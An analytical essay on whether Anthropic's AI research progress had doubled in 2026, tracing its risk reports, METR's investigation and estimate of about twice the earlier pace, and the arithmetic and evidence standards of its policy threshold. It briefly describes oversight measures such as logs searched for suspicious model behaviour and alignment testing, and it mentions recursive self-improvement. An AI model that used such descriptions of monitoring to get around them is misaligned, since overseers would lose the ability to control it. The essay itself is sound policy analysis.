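"Double the rate" means that one year brings as much progress as two years used to. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a normal year. Together they improve models as much as a ninefold increase in computing power would. Two such years give 9 × 9, so doubled progress is an 81-fold gain in one year. If *a* is the new pace divided by the old one, then

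yearly gain = 9^*a*

An 18-fold gain might sound like a doubling, but it would be only about 1.3 times the normal pace.

Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double progress. If computing power keeps growing threefold in the example, algorithms have to improve 27-fold to reach 81. That 27-fold improvement is three times their normal pace, because 27 is 3 × 3 × 3. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, arrives at a similar figure. She squares it because she assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so tripling the pace of algorithmic improvement requires researchers to work nine times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, she gets a range of 4 to 9 times, then raises her guess to about 10 because ideas get harder to find.

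The gain needed to double progress is about 5.3 by the formula in the Redwood Research essay, but Anthropic estimated about 40 in April. According to Cotra, Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12, which would be enough by her estimate or Redwood's but far too little by Anthropic's. So even if the staff reports are accurate, they can't show whether progress has doubled.

Past the threshold, Anthropic plans to take on ambitious security research, keep complete logs of critical AI development work, and use AI to search those logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans to test its models' alignment systematically and to do internal testing that finds more ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes. It would report its progress publicly, with outside review. Its stricter recommendations, such as protecting models from teams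 backed by leading states, are for the whole industry, and Anthropic has not promised to follow them alone. Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to a delay only if it is also clearly ahead of its competitors.

### February: a survey of 16 staff

In its February risk report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low" because it thought Claude Opus 4.6 was far from being able to do all the research itself. Anthropic's own tests gave this judgement little support. The model was at or near the top score on most tasks in one internal suite. On another suite it scored 0.613, and Anthropic would have ruled out equivalence to an entry-level researcher if the score had been below 0.6.

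Much of the case therefore rested on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether the model, given better tools, could probably replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and reported that none of them thought so. Staff said the model could not manage ambiguous week-long tasks and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities.

The same people estimated that the model raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%. If they meant that they worked that much faster, Redwood's formula would put the overall speed of AI progress at 1.1 times normal for the lowest answer, 1.3 for the median and 2.4, more than double, for the highest. Anthropic also tracked the pace of improvement directly and estimated, with "low confidence", that it had been fairly steady for about a year.

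METR reviewed this part of the report and found the evidence inadequate. It criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them, and noted that its earlier research had found answers to such surveys poorly calibrated. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". Even if 15 randomly chosen employees all said no, up to 18% of the staff might have said yes (at 95% confidence). The survey would also still have measured opinion instead of ability.

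METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. It would probably have disagreed if Anthropic's report had been its only evidence. It also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation, although AI could speed up research a great deal before it replaced anyone. By the autumn, the argument was mostly about that possibility.

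### August: "not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's August report covered its models as of 15 July and rated the risk from automated research "low". A security commentator's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes the company as noticeably less sure than before, because its best task-based tests had saturated. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its products and systems.

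The remaining measures showed the same direction of change but gave different impressions of its size. According to Zvi, the internal Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general capability index, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, which Zvi considered a big jump. Zvi suspects that the index understates Model 2's capability because Anthropic built the model for internal research and didn't give it a full range of general skills.

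Anthropic publicly acknowledged that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR was able to read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

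From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In the policy's example, that would be a 76-fold yearly gain, compared with 81-fold for an acceleration of two. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The arithmetic supports METR's point. If the estimate was 1.97, an underestimate of only 0.03, or about 1.5%, would put the true figure at two. That is 11 days of normal progress per year, and nobody can measure the pace of AI research that precisely. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which is a fair reason to think the true figure was below two. But the company did not say publicly how close its estimate was to two, or that the true figure might be above two.

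The risk rating could still be right with a much larger error, because nothing in particular changes when AI progress reaches exactly double its earlier rate. METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low, while finding it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) adds in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

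Anthropic's judgment that its July models were below the threshold affected whether the report needed outside review. If Anthropic had placed them above it, its policy could have required a full outside review of the redacted report, with comments due within 30 days. Instead, a review was required only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requested one, and Zvi notes that the Trust had not. METR did review the section as part of a wider investigation, but its comments came out almost 12 weeks after the report.

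### November: METR's estimate and Anthropic's determination

For that investigation, METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR published the results on 5 November, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises them. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

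The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that merges many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was. Or other companies may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks.

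| New pace divided by old | Yearly gain if the normal gain is ninefold | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 17-fold | Low end of METR's overall range |
| 1.4 | 22-fold | Index with all developers' models |
| 1.9 | 65-fold | Index with Anthropic's models |
| 1.97 | 76-fold | METR's calculation from the private August report |
| 2 | 81-fold | Anthropic's threshold |
| 3 | 729-fold | High end of METR's overall range |

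METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

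Zinner traces Anthropic's position through successive versions of the prospectus for its planned public share sale. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had determined it had met the threshold. It said it based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

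The day before, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 and said in its system card that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, using a section heading to accuse the company of gaslighting its readers. Zinner thinks both statements can be true, because the system card covers only Mythos 5.2, while the determination covers the progress Anthropic expects as a company.

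The evidence on the model itself supports the system card. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Still, someone who read only the system card on 9 November would not have guessed that Anthropic was about to declare the threshold met.

### What "faster than before" settled

The evidence that Anthropic's models were improving faster than before was fairly strong. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 excludes 1, and even the least favourable analysis gave 1.1. This was enough to justify any precaution that would be worth taking at every plausible pace. For example, if complete logs of AI development are worth keeping when progress is 1.3 times as fast as before, Anthropic could decide to keep them without knowing whether progress was 2 or 3 times as fast.

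Knowing only that AI progress is speeding up is also a reason to assess risks more often, but it isn't enough to determine how often. Suppose a company wants each report to cover as much progress as six months used to bring. It would need a report every 4.6 months if the pace were 1.3 times normal, every three months if it had doubled and every two months if it had tripled. Anthropic's policy calls for reports every three to six months, so even its shortest interval would be too long at the top of METR's range.

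It was harder to establish whether progress had doubled, because the estimates were close to the threshold. If we assume a lognormal distribution with a median of 1.9 and a 95% range that ends at 2.8, the chance that the pace had at least doubled is about 40%. Giving some weight to the lower figure for all developers would reduce that chance.

Anthropic's response to a 40% probability that AI progress had doubled should depend on its decision rule. If the threshold counts as met only when doubling is more likely than not, Anthropic had not met it. Its 2025 policy was to assume the worst when it could not rule out a danger, and under that policy it clearly had met the threshold. If Anthropic weighs the harm from each mistake, it should take the extra precautions unless taking them unnecessarily would do more than about two-thirds as much harm as wrongly omitting them. A developer using maximin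 over METR's range would act as if progress had tripled.

Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report. Her reading is reasonable if "about twice" is close enough, and the policy's wording does not require proof. But METR's baseline is Anthropic's average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy's is its fastest extended progress without AI's help. METR's ratio would be too high for this purpose if that fastest progress was quicker than the average, as it may have been. AI may also have already contributed to progress during METR's baseline period, which would make the ratio too low.

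The ratio also depends on the index. "Twice as fast" is meaningful only if a point represents the same amount of progress at the top of the scale as it does lower down, and benchmarks may not meet this condition, as Lewis argued. METR's finding covers well-specified tasks, whereas the policy refers to capabilities overall.

### How "expect" and "plausible" lower the evidence required

If the policy had required Anthropic to observe a doubling, the company would have recognised one late. Suppose the pace doubled overnight and Anthropic measured it as an average over the previous 12 months. The average would be 1.5 times normal after six months and would reach 2 after a year. By then, the company would have made two years' worth of progress at the normal pace under its old precautions. In its filing, Anthropic acknowledged that much of its evidence comes from "lagging indicators" like this.

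Allowing the company to act on what it expects avoids the delay, but the policy does not limit how far ahead the company can look. If the pace is 1.7 times normal and rises by 0.1 each month, it will reach 2 in three months. A company would then meet the threshold by looking six months ahead but not by looking one month ahead. A company that expects AI to automate research eventually could say that it met the threshold years ago. As Zinner points out, Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when.

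The policy requires only that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, which is a lower standard than establishing that AI caused it. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to only 1.8 times normal. That would meet the policy's standard, though not one that required AI to cause a full doubling by itself. In August, Anthropic was fairly confident that the speed-up in 2025 had come mainly from other factors, though it considered AI a key factor in its continuation. Separating those causes could take months, and under this wording Anthropic does not have to finish before it acts.

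A lower standard of evidence makes false alarms more likely. The extra false alarms are acceptable when the response is better logging and security research, which would be useful anyway. The lower standard would be harder to defend if crossing the threshold automatically stopped all development.

### Earlier and easier thresholds

Anthropic's policy includes the remark that it may be sensible to add "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with less demanding requirements. The events of 2026 support this. If the policy had also had a threshold at 1.5 times the normal pace, METR's interval for Anthropic's own models would have been enough to show that the company had reached it, although the figure for all developers would still have left room for argument. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Anthropic's system card for Opus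 5.5 had given a speed-up of at least 1.5 about six weeks earlier. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.)

Anthropic has since published some measures that could serve as easier thresholds. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of Anthropic's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic could, for instance, commit to complete logging once AI did a stated share of the research, which it can measure without waiting for a trend to appear in benchmark scores. But a given share of the work doesn't translate into a known gain in speed, so the company would have to choose the threshold by judgement.

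An easier threshold also helps only if the company keeps to it. In February, Opus 4.6 passed the 0.6 mark on Anthropic's research suite, and the company relied on other evidence to conclude that the model was still far from the danger. That conclusion was probably right, and METR agreed with it, but the mark did not determine it. In his commentary on the August report, Zvi expects AI companies to change or work around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects them to act on an obvious danger that their thresholds miss. He would still prefer companies to honour thresholds that seem unimportant, because otherwise they will be tempted to explain away the important ones when rushing to release a model.

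### What outsiders can check

METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This is a legitimate safety reason, since publishing the methods behind the acceleration could spread it to companies with weaker precautions. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and readers can't tell how much each reason mattered for a given redaction.

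METR's overall estimate of about two, which it reached after seeing the redacted evidence, is close to the 1.9 from the published index, so outsiders have a fair idea of where the estimate of the pace comes from. They have much less basis for judging the claim that AI caused 80% of the acceleration because, according to Cotra, METR's reasons for attributing most of it to AI were redacted. Mowshowitz reports that the analysis of bottlenecks was also redacted.

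Public data alone suggest less acceleration, since including the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz thinks someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old rate. He was not surprised by METR's result and takes the redactions to mean that the full case is stronger than the public one. That is possible, but METR also said much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. He praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and suggests that Congress subpoena the full report.

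Anthropic's determination is harder to check than METR's estimate because it rests on the company's expectations. Zinner notes that METR could not discuss some material, including forecasts for future models. Even the February report, which had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, relied substantially on non-public evidence, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

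Outside review could partly make up for this, because reviewers would see a nearly unredacted report and could say publicly whether they agreed with the redactions. But the requirement for a full review applies to models past the threshold, and Anthropic has said that it meets the threshold as a company but that its newest released model does not. Its plans for a company past the threshold include outside review of its progress, but it is unclear whether the whole report must also be reviewed. Anthropic said in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications" of its determination. Under the policy, its next risk report is due by mid-February 2027.
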